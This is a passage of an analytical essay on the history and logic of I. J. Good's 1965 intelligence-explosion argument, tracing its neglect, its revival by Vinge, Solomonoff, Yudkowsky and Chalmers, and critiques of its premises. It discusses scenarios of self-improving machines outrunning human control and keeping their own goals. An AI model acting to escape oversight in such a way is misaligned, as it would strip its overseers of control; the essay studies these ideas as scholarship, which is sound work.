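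Researchers still made some large claims despite worries about funding. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum written with American government funding in mind, McCarthy said that machines would ultimately do any intellectual task people can do, and do it faster. Researchers who needed grants may have been more reluctant to discuss what could go wrong than to promise a great deal.

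The decline of neural networks fits the dates even less well. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple networks had serious limits, and research money for networks soon fell to almost nothing. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* dates the "AI winter", a period of reduced interest in the field, from that book. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a huge neural network, so the decline could have made his whole paper look out of date.

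But AI researchers had four years to respond to Good before the book appeared, and there is little sign that they did. The revival of his argument, which ran from Vinge in 1993 to Chalmers in 2010, also came too early to be explained by the success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and had its breakthroughs only in 2012. The argument doesn't depend on networks either. Their decline may have meant that fewer people read Good's pages on cell assemblies, but it does not explain why people neglected his paragraph about the explosion.

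### Nothing to do next

Good warned readers that he had no blueprint for the machine. He did not apologise for speculating, because he thought the early stages of any endeavour need the most speculation. He wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small".

Good did suggest some smaller projects. He thought chess programs would be more interesting if the pieces on the back row were shuffled before each game. By his count this gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions, so a program could not win with a stored opening trap. He also wanted experiments on his theory of meaning, which he expected to be laborious and expensive. But no result in shuffled chess or brain research would have shown whether an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion, and researchers could accept Good's whole argument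 without changing anything about their work.

If the lack of a research programme was the obstacle, people who do not need experiments should have taken up the argument first, and they largely did. Vinge wrote novels, and Bostrom and Chalmers are philosophers. Muehlhauser classified 65 forecasts of human-level AI and attributed 18 of them to a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on internet mailing lists. But philosophers did not need experiments in 1970 either, and they left the argument alone for another thirty years or so. The lack of a research programme is therefore a good explanation of why AI researchers neglected the argument, but it does not explain well why philosophers did too.

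### Speculation and respectability

Chalmers's explanation fits poorly with the early years, when leading AI researchers often speculated in public. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1961 Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Good's argument could hardly have been too speculative to mention in a field that tolerated these claims.

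By the mid-1970s such claims had become more embarrassing. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the field's failed predictions. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that his field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984, during the boom in expert systems, he opened a panel discussion by warning that excessive expectations could end in disaster.

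Talk of this kind could cause a researcher trouble, as it did for Minsky in 1970. *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person. It would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Minsky vehemently denied saying this and later called the quotation made up. The article had other faults, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Minsky may have objected mainly to the date, since two years earlier Clarke had quoted him as seeing no reason for machines to stop near the human level. Still, anyone who followed the affair would have learned to be careful with reporters.

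This caution explains the silence after 1973 much better than the silence before it. From 1965 to 1973 the field was at its most optimistic, and researchers risked relatively little by asking what would happen after machines caught up with people. I think they more likely left the argument alone in those years because it gave them nothing to do next.

Another possible explanation is that the field was small. One reply in the forum thread *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks* proposes that the share of AI publishing devoted to risks has hardly changed, while the field has become vastly larger. If one paper in a thousand dealt with risks, a field that published 200 papers a year would produce one every five years, which would look like neglect. But the reply gives no figures, and between 1993 and 2010 the argument revived mostly outside AI publishing, where the field's growth would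 have had little effect.

### Good's dates

Good gave at least four forecasts in eleven years:

| Forecast made | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5: about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine at the level of a "baby Newton" or better, then explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not before the end of the century |
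| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All of these dates passed without anyone building the machine. By 1970 Good had also moved his estimate later. The middle of his range was 20 years away in 1959 and 16 in 1962, but 24 in 1970.

Good's failed predictions cannot explain why people neglected his argument at first, because his earliest single date, 1978, was thirteen years after the paper came out. The failures also did not deter the people who revived the argument. Interest grew in the 1990s and 2000s, just as his last dates were passing, and the new writers predicted dates of their own. Vinge, for example, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

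Good's dates concern only when somebody will build the machine, so a missed date is not direct evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Similarly, if someone predicts that a dam will break by Friday and that the valley will flood when it does, a dam that holds past Friday doesn't show that the valley would stay dry if it broke later.

The dates do count against Good's judgement of how hard the machine would be to build. The 1965 forecast does him the least damage, because "more probable than not" leaves plenty of room for failure. Suppose he meant 60%, and a sceptic at the time would have said 10%. The machine's absence in 2000 had a probability of 0.4 on Good's view and 0.9 on the sceptic's. In the units Good used at Bletchley, the weight of evidence for the sceptic is

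10 × log10(0.9 / 0.4) ≈ 3.5 decibans

Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the sceptic about a 69% chance, a modest change. Good's narrower forecasts of 1959 and 1970 did worse, although he never said how confident he was in either range.

The 1959 forecast has a condition that is easy to miss. Good gave his range only for the case in which somebody built the brain within the next hundred years, which he considered "odds on". Suppose he put that at 60%, and was 90% sure that if it happened at all by 2059, it would happen by 1989. Once 1989 had passed, he should have revised the chance of seeing it by 2059 to

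(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.13

On these assumed figures, a missed date should have raised doubt that the brain would arrive within the century he allowed, as well as moving the expected date back. Later progress in AI is separate evidence and could raise the probability again. That century has more than thirty years left.

Good was at least as confident about the intelligence explosion as he was about his dates, but he tied that claim to no date that could prove it wrong. His record on dates gives readers a reason to discount his word "unquestionably", but to refute the argument they would still have to find a faulty step in it.

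### The case for leaving it alone

In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered what people would do if machines became cleverer than they are and started to take over. Muehlhauser quotes his answer that this problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. Shannon wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, engineers would not know how to connect them to simulate a brain. Good hoped to avoid this difficulty by leaving much of the wiring to chance. Shannon thought work on brain-like networks was important but expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain. Firschein (1973) still described machines as "remote" from anything like human thought.

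No such machine was in sight, so researchers could argue about little except possibilities. John Pierce of Bell Labs made the point in 1961, after Minsky had offered some bets on what computers would eventually do. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. He said people tended to talk about future events that nobody could rule out, and called this "good clean fun".

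The researchers also had other worries. McDermott still argued in 2012 that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important to discuss than the singularity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of people's dependence on the internet.

To my mind the best argument for leaving it alone is McCarthy's, that people would know more later. Suppose that a year's work on safeguards would be k times as useful if done ten years from now, when researchers know more about the machines, and that a is the chance that the machine arrives before then and makes the work too late. Waiting is better if

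(1 − a) × k > 1

If later work is twice as useful, waiting is better unless the machine has at least an even chance of arriving first. Hardly anyone in 1965 thought it would come within ten years. History also gives the case for waiting some support. Powell points out that the Lake Como group had in mind symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that researchers later largely abandoned it for neural networks. Many safeguards designed in detail for the programs of 1972 would probably have been useless.

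The formula assumes that people can do all the work at the end. If each step depends on the one before, hiring more people can't easily make up for a late start. Some of the early thinking would also have remained useful, since several of the dangers on Green's list, such as fierce competition and programs that nobody can understand, did appear, although the technology was different.

The defence that no machine was near is also stronger in hindsight than it was at the time. Michie reported a poll of computer scientists in 1973. According to Muehlhauser's breakdown, 27% of those who answered expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, another 32% within 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. They may have been too optimistic, but people have to decide what to think about based on what they believe, and many of them believed that such machines would arrive in their own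 or their children's lifetimes.

The claim that nothing could be tested is only partly right. There was no ultraintelligent machine to test, but researchers could have used the records to check how much research effort it had taken to improve computers up to then, and whether each improvement was getting harder.

### A hundred people

Good had answered the charge of prematurity in 1970 by arguing that such large consequences deserve thought even if they are unlikely. Chalmers made the same argument in 2012, writing that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. He told McDermott and Dennett that a more important topic does not make this one unimportant, and that a hundred people working on it would still leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

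The force of this depends on a quantity that Chalmers left open. Let p be the chance of an explosion, e the chance that the thinking turns a bad outcome into a good one, and V the value of that difference. The work is worth its cost C if

p × e × V > C

A hundred people at $200,000 a year would cost $200 million over a decade. If p is 1% and e is one in a thousand, V has to be more than $20 trillion to justify that cost, which is less than the American economy produces in a year. Almost anyone would value humanity's survival at far more than that. If e is one in a million, V has to be a thousand times larger, and if e is zero, no value of V is enough.

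Sceptics can therefore accept the 1% and still object that early work would have no effect. That objection was reasonable in 1970, when nobody knew what the machine would be like and there was no system to test safeguards on. Early work might even have done harm if it persuaded more people to build the machine than to make it safe, and Good's own paper was partly an appeal for money to build one.

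Chalmers conceded that the thinking might not improve the outcome much, but answered that nobody could judge this without "a good bit of thinking first". I find this convincing, but it only justifies paying a few people to find out whether there is anything useful to do, and stopping if they find nothing. A permanent staff of a hundred would need a stronger argument.

Michie's two-year study would have been a trial of roughly this kind, though its subject was broader than Good's argument. AI researchers in the 1970s had good reason not to build their careers on the intelligence explosion, but their lack of interest in a £4,000 study is much harder to defend, given that so many in the field expected machines to match people within fifty years.

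## Whether the later debate came from Good

A novelist, an AI researcher outside the universities and a seventeen-year-old on a mailing list made the argument again in the 1980s and 1990s. Good had made it first, but whether the later debate came from his paper depends on whether these three got the argument from him or worked it out themselves, not on how often people cited the paper.

A similar argument is weak evidence of borrowing, since von Neumann and Campbell came close to Good's argument before he made it. Shared use of a rare word is better evidence, and Clarke, Lukasiewicz and Evans all used "ultraintelligent". They almost certainly got it from Good, directly or at second hand.

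### Vinge in 1983

Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a 900-word opinion piece about the idea in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in his bibliography as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reprints a passage in which Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He wrote partly as a novelist. To set a story more than a century ahead in a world readers could understand, he needed a nuclear war in between. The passage is about how far into the future people can see, and it does not mention Good, an explosion, or machines that design other machines.

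In 2001 Vinge told the magazine *Locus* that the idea had come to him on a panel. He had been talking about such things, as others had before him, when it occurred to him that everything would change very soon after machines reached the human level, because "the creative impetus would not be from us". He did not tell *Locus* who the others were.

Good may have been one of them. In the notes to his 1993 essay, Vinge says he clearly remembers hearing about Good's Meta-Golden Rule sometime in the 1960s, though he could not find where Good had published it. But that rule, which is about how to treat one's inferiors, is a different idea from the intelligence explosion, and the 1983 passage has none of Good's vocabulary. Vinge probably did not have the 1965 paper in mind when he wrote it.

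### Solomonoff's equations

The case for independence is stronger for Ray Solomonoff, who was interested in the subject before Good published anything on it. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) recounts that he ran the science fiction club at the University of Chicago and, in his third year there, called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Nobody responded. He graduated in 1951, so his call came about twenty years before Good made a similar appeal with a similar result.

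Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen to the price of computing once machines did the research. By his estimate, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every four years, thanks to the work of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. If people then built ten thousand machines, each about as capable as one of those researchers, there would be twice as many researchers and the doubling time would fall to two years. As computing got cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial researchers, who would make computing cheaper still.

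He put this into two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Together the equations give

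dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The growth rate here depends on the square of c, so once c is large each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, whereas in ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. As a result, c reaches infinity on a definite date. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human research community, and Solomonoff put the date 4.62 years away. With R at 0.1 it was 11.11 years away, and with R at 0.01 it was 21.51, so cutting the spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. (Solving the equation again gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier, too small a difference to affect the comparison.)

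Solomonoff did not expect an actual infinity because, he wrote, an infinity in science usually means that the equations are no longer valid. The weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate, since past declines had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. But he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He compared the effect to presenting people with relativity, cars, nuclear weapons, lasers and the rest of a century's discoveries in a single year.

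This is the speed explosion, which does not require a machine cleverer than a person. Solomonoff's machines become cheaper and more numerous, so the work gets done sooner. In an afterthought, he allowed that many minds joined in one machine would achieve far more than the same number working separately. He also hoped that machines would explain each new technology to people and predict its social effects. Good had also wanted the machine's help, but Solomonoff did not ask whether a machine would be willing to help.

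His essay does not cite Good. It refers only to works by AI researchers, himself included, and he took the idea of self-improvement from their experiments. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried to get their General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat had tried to get his program Eurisko to find good rules of thumb for its own use. Both attempts failed, though Lenat remained optimistic. These were small practical trials of something like Good's central step, and the researchers seem to have arrived at it without him.

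One possible route from Good to Solomonoff is through Minsky, who was a close friend of Solomonoff's from the early 1950s and a consultant on Good's 1962 anthology. He could easily have mentioned the intelligence explosion to Solomonoff, but there is no sign in the essay that he did.

### Yudkowsky in 1996

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known advocate of the idea of an intelligence explosion, began with Solomonoff's kind of argument. In November 1996 he was debating on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. He had written that "a smarter being has an increased capacity to invent still smarter beings", and that everything therefore goes to infinity. This is very close to Good's argument. Robin Hanson replied that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to achieve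 it.

Yudkowsky (1996) answered that he did not need greater smartness at all. Computer power doubled every two years. If computers were doing the research, it would double every two years of *their* time, and they would think twice as fast after each doubling. Measured on an ordinary calendar, the doublings would take

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The sum never exceeds 4, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. After ten of them, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast, with about a day and a half of the four years left.

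People on the list found problems within a day. Hanson replied that computer power was not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had to show why each doubling should keep taking two subjective years. William Kitchen (1996) pointed out that designers already used computers to lay out and test new ones, and that the number of designers had grown. The two-year doubling already included this help. If designers had better tools each time and still needed two years, each doubling was taking more work than the last. Kitchen thought intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time, but expected it to stay roughly constant after that.

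The series also fails if any part of the cycle cannot be sped up. Suppose that each new generation takes three months of factory work, however fast the designers think. Ten generations then take about six and a half years, a hundred take about 29, and no finite time is enough for infinitely many. Speed would still double about every three months, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

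Chalmers later combined the speed explosion with the intelligence explosion. He calculated that if each machine produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this can go on indefinitely, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. The four-year figure comes from the doubling of speed. He added that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point.

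In 1996 Hanson objected to the step that Good had called unquestionable. Apart from Good's associate editor in 1962, hardly anyone had made that objection in print. It now came up over a weekend among people who were not discussing Good. Neither Yudkowsky's post nor Kitchen's mentions him.

The following Monday, Yudkowsky told the list about his new essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. He described it as an attempt to convey "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". Both that theme and the word "Singularity" are Vinge's. The extract Chalmers prints repeats the shrinking series and does not mention Good.

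Still, Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the argument is weaker evidence of independent discovery than the versions from 1983 and 1985. Vinge's 1993 essay had quoted Good's paragraph, and anyone who used the word "Singularity" in Vinge's sense had probably read the essay or talked to someone who had. Yudkowsky could have picked up Good's argument from Vinge without knowing whose it was.

### Vinge looks for precursors

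Vinge told *Locus* that when NASA asked him for a talk in the early 1990s, he wrote an essay in which he "also tried to look at precursors". By his own account, then, he looked for them after he had the idea.

The order of the essay supports him. Vinge first argues in his own words that minds greater than human will speed up progress, including progress in making still greater minds. He compares this to evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would bring another change of the same kind. He turns to von Neumann and then to Good only after this, as people who had seen some of it earlier. His argument would have been just as strong without the quotation from Good.

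Vinge's subject was also wider than Good's paragraph. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive: a computer might "wake up", a large computer network might, people might become so closely linked to computers that together they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Good's machine is an example of the first. Vinge suspected improving people would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped this route would also be clearly safer, but concluded that it was not.

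Vinge's quotation differs slightly from what Good wrote. He joined the famous paragraph, from page 33, to a forecast from the conclusions on page 78, with only an ellipsis between them. Good had introduced those conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer", but in Vinge's version the forecast that somebody would probably build the machine before 2000 comes straight after the argument and looks like part of it. Vinge also dropped the end of the forecast, where Good gives the intelligence explosion as the reason people need make no further inventions.

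Vinge drew on Good as someone who had seen the possibility early and had clearly described runaway growth in machine intelligence. Vinge added the claim that nobody could foresee what came next. He also argued that it probably couldn't be prevented, because every advance in automation gives such an advantage in trade, war and even art that a country which forbade it would only ensure that someone else got it first. When he prepared a talk for the Accelerating Change conference in 2005, he put Good's paper at the top of his reading on what might happen if AI research succeeded, next to a book by the physicist Hannes Alfvén.

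### From a precursor to a source

On 13 September 1999 Robert J. Bradbury created an online transcription of Good's whole paper. Until then, most people who wanted to check Vinge's quotation would have had to find a library with the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. In March 2005 Virginia Tech reissued part of the 58-page paper as a three-page technical report. Both came too late to have prompted Vinge, Solomonoff or the young Yudkowsky, but they made it much easier for later writers to quote Good.

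*Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) describes Kurzweil as "yielding priority" to Good, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), for the moment when machines start to design better machines. But Kurzweil based his own case on the steady acceleration of technology and an estimate of when engineers would be able to copy a human brain. He brought Good's idea to a much larger audience. Hutter credits the popularity of the singularity to Kurzweil's two books and to the internet, which let a small community form around it.

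Yudkowsky took more from Good. In 2007 he sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools and named Good as the representative of one, the "intelligence explosion" school. The other two were the "accelerating change" school, which he associated with Kurzweil and which extends technological trends into the future, and Vinge's "event horizon" school, which holds that the future after superhuman intelligence is unpredictable.

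By then Yudkowsky had abandoned his own 1996 argument, which he had made without Good, for one that he credited to Good. On his website, he writes that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the regular doubling of computer power on which his four-year series depended. He also declares everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

Yudkowsky changed Good's argument by making self-modification central. As he explains the term, Good's intelligence explosion begins when a sufficiently smart AI can rewrite itself. In Good's paper, the machine designs other machines, and self-improvement comes up only in reply to an objection. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk cited Good for the idea of self-modification and contrasted it with human progress. People make discoveries that help them make further discoveries, but nobody has yet rewritten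 the brain that makes them. An AI that could rewrite itself would also improve the mind that makes the discoveries.

Yudkowsky also added an argument about motives. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he does not want people to die. Yudkowsky argues that a mind that can modify itself precisely will likewise tend to keep the goals it started with. This bears on the weak point in Good's condition, which is whether docility would survive a long series of improvements. If Yudkowsky is right, a docile machine would try to stay docile, but a machine with bad goals would also try to keep them, so the outcome would depend on the first machine's goals.

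AI researchers were also using the term "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the president of their main professional association in America convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records that there was scepticism on the panel about an intelligence explosion, though some members recommended more research on it.

In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon defined the intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". Their definition starts at a lower level than Good's and ends at a higher one. Good began with a machine already far above the cleverest person, so unlike Muehlhauser and Salamon, he did not have to explain how machines would get there from the human level. They cited four of Good's works, from 1959 to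 1982, when most writers knew only one.

The following year Yudkowsky analyzed Good's thesis at length and in technical detail. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes the passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, and spends much of its length on the problem raised by that condition. By this stage Good was fully a source for the debate, since writers began from his paragraph and tried to work out whether it was true.

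Later writers also began to read their own ideas into Good's paper. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* attributes to Good an AI that becomes ultraintelligent by recursively enhancing itself. Clarke and Yudkowsky describe that order of events, but Good's machine is ultraintelligent first and then designs better machines. Someone who learned the history from such summaries would think that the later debate repeated Good more closely than it did.

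### The institute and the association

In 1970 Good asked for an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine, and for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000 for a very different purpose, although it can at first look like a late answer to his request.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the institute's purpose was to help create a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than people that could redesign itself repeatedly, becoming more intelligent each time, until it passed the human level. He wanted it finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would lead to a war that killed everybody, and he thought people had to build the AI first.

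In 1999 Yudkowsky proposed to raise money in Silicon Valley and to start a whole industry around the AI, because he thought one private group would be too slow. He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose any attempt to regulate AI development, or to get round the regulations if the attempt succeeded. Good had wanted people in 1970 to stop and think about safeguards, whereas Yudkowsky worried more that safeguards would get in the way.

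The plan is closer to Good's 1965 paper, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early and includes an appeal for money. The plan also specifies the danger that Good had left vague. But the chapter that makes this case does not mention Good. It names Lenat's Eurisko, which Solomonoff had discussed in 1985, as the best existing example of a seed AI.

The institute that Yudkowsky co-founded was most likely not a response to Good. The founders could have read the 1965 paper, which had been online for ten months, but Good's request for an association appeared in his 1970 article. The researchers who tracked that article down in 2012 believed that Muehlhauser and Salamon, who worked at the same institute, would be the first to cite it for what it said about superintelligence. If the founders had known of Good's request, their colleagues would hardly have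 had to rediscover it twelve years later. This evidence is indirect, but there is no evidence to the contrary.

The institute did move towards what he had asked for. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky turned to how a mind could rewrite itself, including the parts that do the rewriting, without losing its goals. Good had made a similar shift between 1965 and 1970.

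The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had yet another origin. In 2005 a donor named Martin gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's institute. *The misfit prodigy* recounts the institute's lore that Bostrom had won Martin over at a dinner by talking about existential risk (threats to the survival or future of humanity) and transhumanism (the project of using technology to go beyond human limits).

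### A respectable ancestor

Several scholars trace the whole debate to that second interest. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) follows transhumanist ideas of the future from the 1960s onwards, mostly in American sources. It discusses artificial superintelligence alongside nanotechnology and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. This fits the history of the Extropians' list and of the 1999 plan, where AI and nanotechnology are in a race.

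Others make the point as an accusation. The philosopher Émile Torres groups transhumanism, belief in the singularity and several related movements into a "bundle". As R. U. Sirius reports in *TESCREALism*, Torres thinks the bundle trivialises the suffering of living people by giving so much weight to the trillions who might exist one day. In a University of Antwerp working paper, Gleiberman argues that transhumanists deliberately switched from optimism to talk of safety and extinction risk while still calling for the same technologies. Grba (2026) writes that speculation about superintelligence and the singularity now influences computer science, academic studies of risk and companies' sales talk.

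If the movement came from there, its members may have quoted Good to make it look more respectable. He was a distinguished statistician who had worked with Turing, and writers who quote him tend to say so. *Data Science at the Singularity* follows the quotation by praising his intellect and mentioning that he worked as Turing's research assistant, and Chalmers calls him an eminent academic. The best evidence comes from Yudkowsky. He tells readers of his website to forget the word "singularity" because it has picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and two paragraphs later he credits Good with the term "intelligence explosion".

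A wish for respectability would be enough to explain why Yudkowsky preferred Good's term, but he also had reason to want precision. The word "singularity" by then covered three different claims, and he was defending only one of them. A separate name would make that clear, and Good had provided one. Since either motive would have led him to Good's term, we cannot tell from his choice which mattered more. Gleiberman's charge has a similar problem, because people who changed their minds about the danger would also have begun to talk about safety.

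The defenders' simpler answer is that priority and influence are separate questions. Good published the argument in 1959 and 1965, before any of these movements took it up, even if nobody in them had heard of him until 1993. Chalmers keeps the two questions separate. He credits Good with the basic argument and acknowledges that others, mostly outside the universities, had discussed Chalmers's own main themes many times before. Citing the first person to make an argument is ordinary scholarly practice. It would be misleading only if the writer implied that the debate had grown out of Good's paper, or that the argument was sound because of his reputation.

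Some writers imply that the later debate came from Good. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* describes Vinge as building on von Neumann and Good, although by his own account he had the idea first and looked for them afterwards. Walsh is more careful, and traces the singularity to "a number of different thinkers". *Some history of singularity* (2011) goes back much further, to philosophies of progress in which improvement accelerates towards some final point. The answer depends on which idea is being traced. The idea of accelerating progress is older than Good, and the idea of a limit on prediction is mainly Vinge's, but Good has the strongest claim to the argument that a machine could take over designing machines and so set off a runaway process.

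Critics have their own reasons to overstate Good's role. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls his hypothesis the foundational premise of the case that AI threatens human existence, and attacks the case through that premise. It quotes him as predicting intelligence "far beyond the human level in all respects", citing page 33, but those words are not in the section of his paper that begins on that page. More importantly, much of the later case does not rest on Good, so refuting his paragraph would leave that part unanswered. Solomonoff's machines never have to be cleverer than people, and two of Vinge's four routes do not require an artificial mind.

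## Whether an intelligence explosion follows from the premises

Good's premises support the claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, and probably a better one than itself. An intelligence explosion requires many such steps, with gains that stay large from one step to the next, and Good gave no reason to expect that they would.

Suppose each machine is 10% better at design than the machine that designed it. After 20 steps, design ability has grown by a factor of 1.1^20, or about 6.7, and after 49 steps by more than a hundred. Now suppose that the first gain is 10% but every later gain is half the one before it: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. The factors then multiply to

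1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Each of these machines designs a better one, as Good said it would, yet none is more than about 21% better than the original designer. Good's premises are true in both cases, so they give no reason to expect one over the other.

Shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling, either, but growth without a ceiling can be so gradual that hardly anyone would call it an explosion. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), ability eventually passes any given level, but it takes about 620 steps to double and about six billion to grow tenfold.

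Chalmers heard a parody of Good's paragraph from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". But nobody expects a teaching explosion. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and pupils' brains have limits. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so if his conclusion is true, it must depend on something about machines that he did not mention.

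### Chalmers's premises

In 2010 Chalmers tried to supply what was missing, in steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step failed. He distinguished three levels of machine. A machine at the human level is at least as intelligent as an average person. A machine above the human level is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. A superintelligence exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He then argued from three premises:

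1. Equivalence: there will be a machine at the human level within centuries.
2. Extension: there will be a machine above the human level within decades of that.
3. Amplification: there will be a superintelligence within decades of that.

Good needed only the third, because he started by assuming an ultraintelligent machine. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers that assumption sufficient for an explosion but much stronger than necessary.

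For the equivalence premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it much faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a smaller role, partly because the evidence is biased, since anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it almost never does. The main critics of the explosion don't contest this premise. Walsh predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass people in 30 or 40 years, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that they may approach human intelligence.

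The extension premise relies on the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Chalmers notes that having children is not an extendible method, since getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be one either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. But people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers thinks somebody will either reach human-level intelligence by an extendible method or find one soon after.

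Walsh objects that this confuses being good at a task with being able to get better at it. He wrote that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition but had not improved itself, so people had to do that work. Machines now do some of it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists examples such as AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and wrote code for new AI systems. Walsh's distinction is still sound, but it does not affect Good's own argument, because Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which includes improving learning algorithms. It does matter for arguments that start from a less capable machine.

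The amplification premise corresponds to Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers argues that the first machine above the human level can create another that exceeds it by at least as much as it exceeds its own makers. The new machine can do the same in turn, and the series continues until it reaches superintelligence. This argument depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good did not state this premise. The thesis is consistent with each machine being 10% more intelligent than the last, but not with gains that halve from one machine to the next.

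The thesis does not have to hold forever. If a superintelligence is a hundred times as intelligent as a person, steady gains of 10% reach that level in 49 steps, and it would not matter if the thesis failed at the fiftieth. McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that he had excluded such a series by definition, since every gain has to be at least δ. His reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether any person or machine could keep producing gains of at least δ.

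Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that Turing's design ability was only fairly slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that gains would stay proportionate through a long series of improvements. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet unable to design a computer, and that it isn't clear Turing's machines could design anything. These criticisms seem right. Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had concentrated on the thesis, since he thought his argument might largely depend on it.

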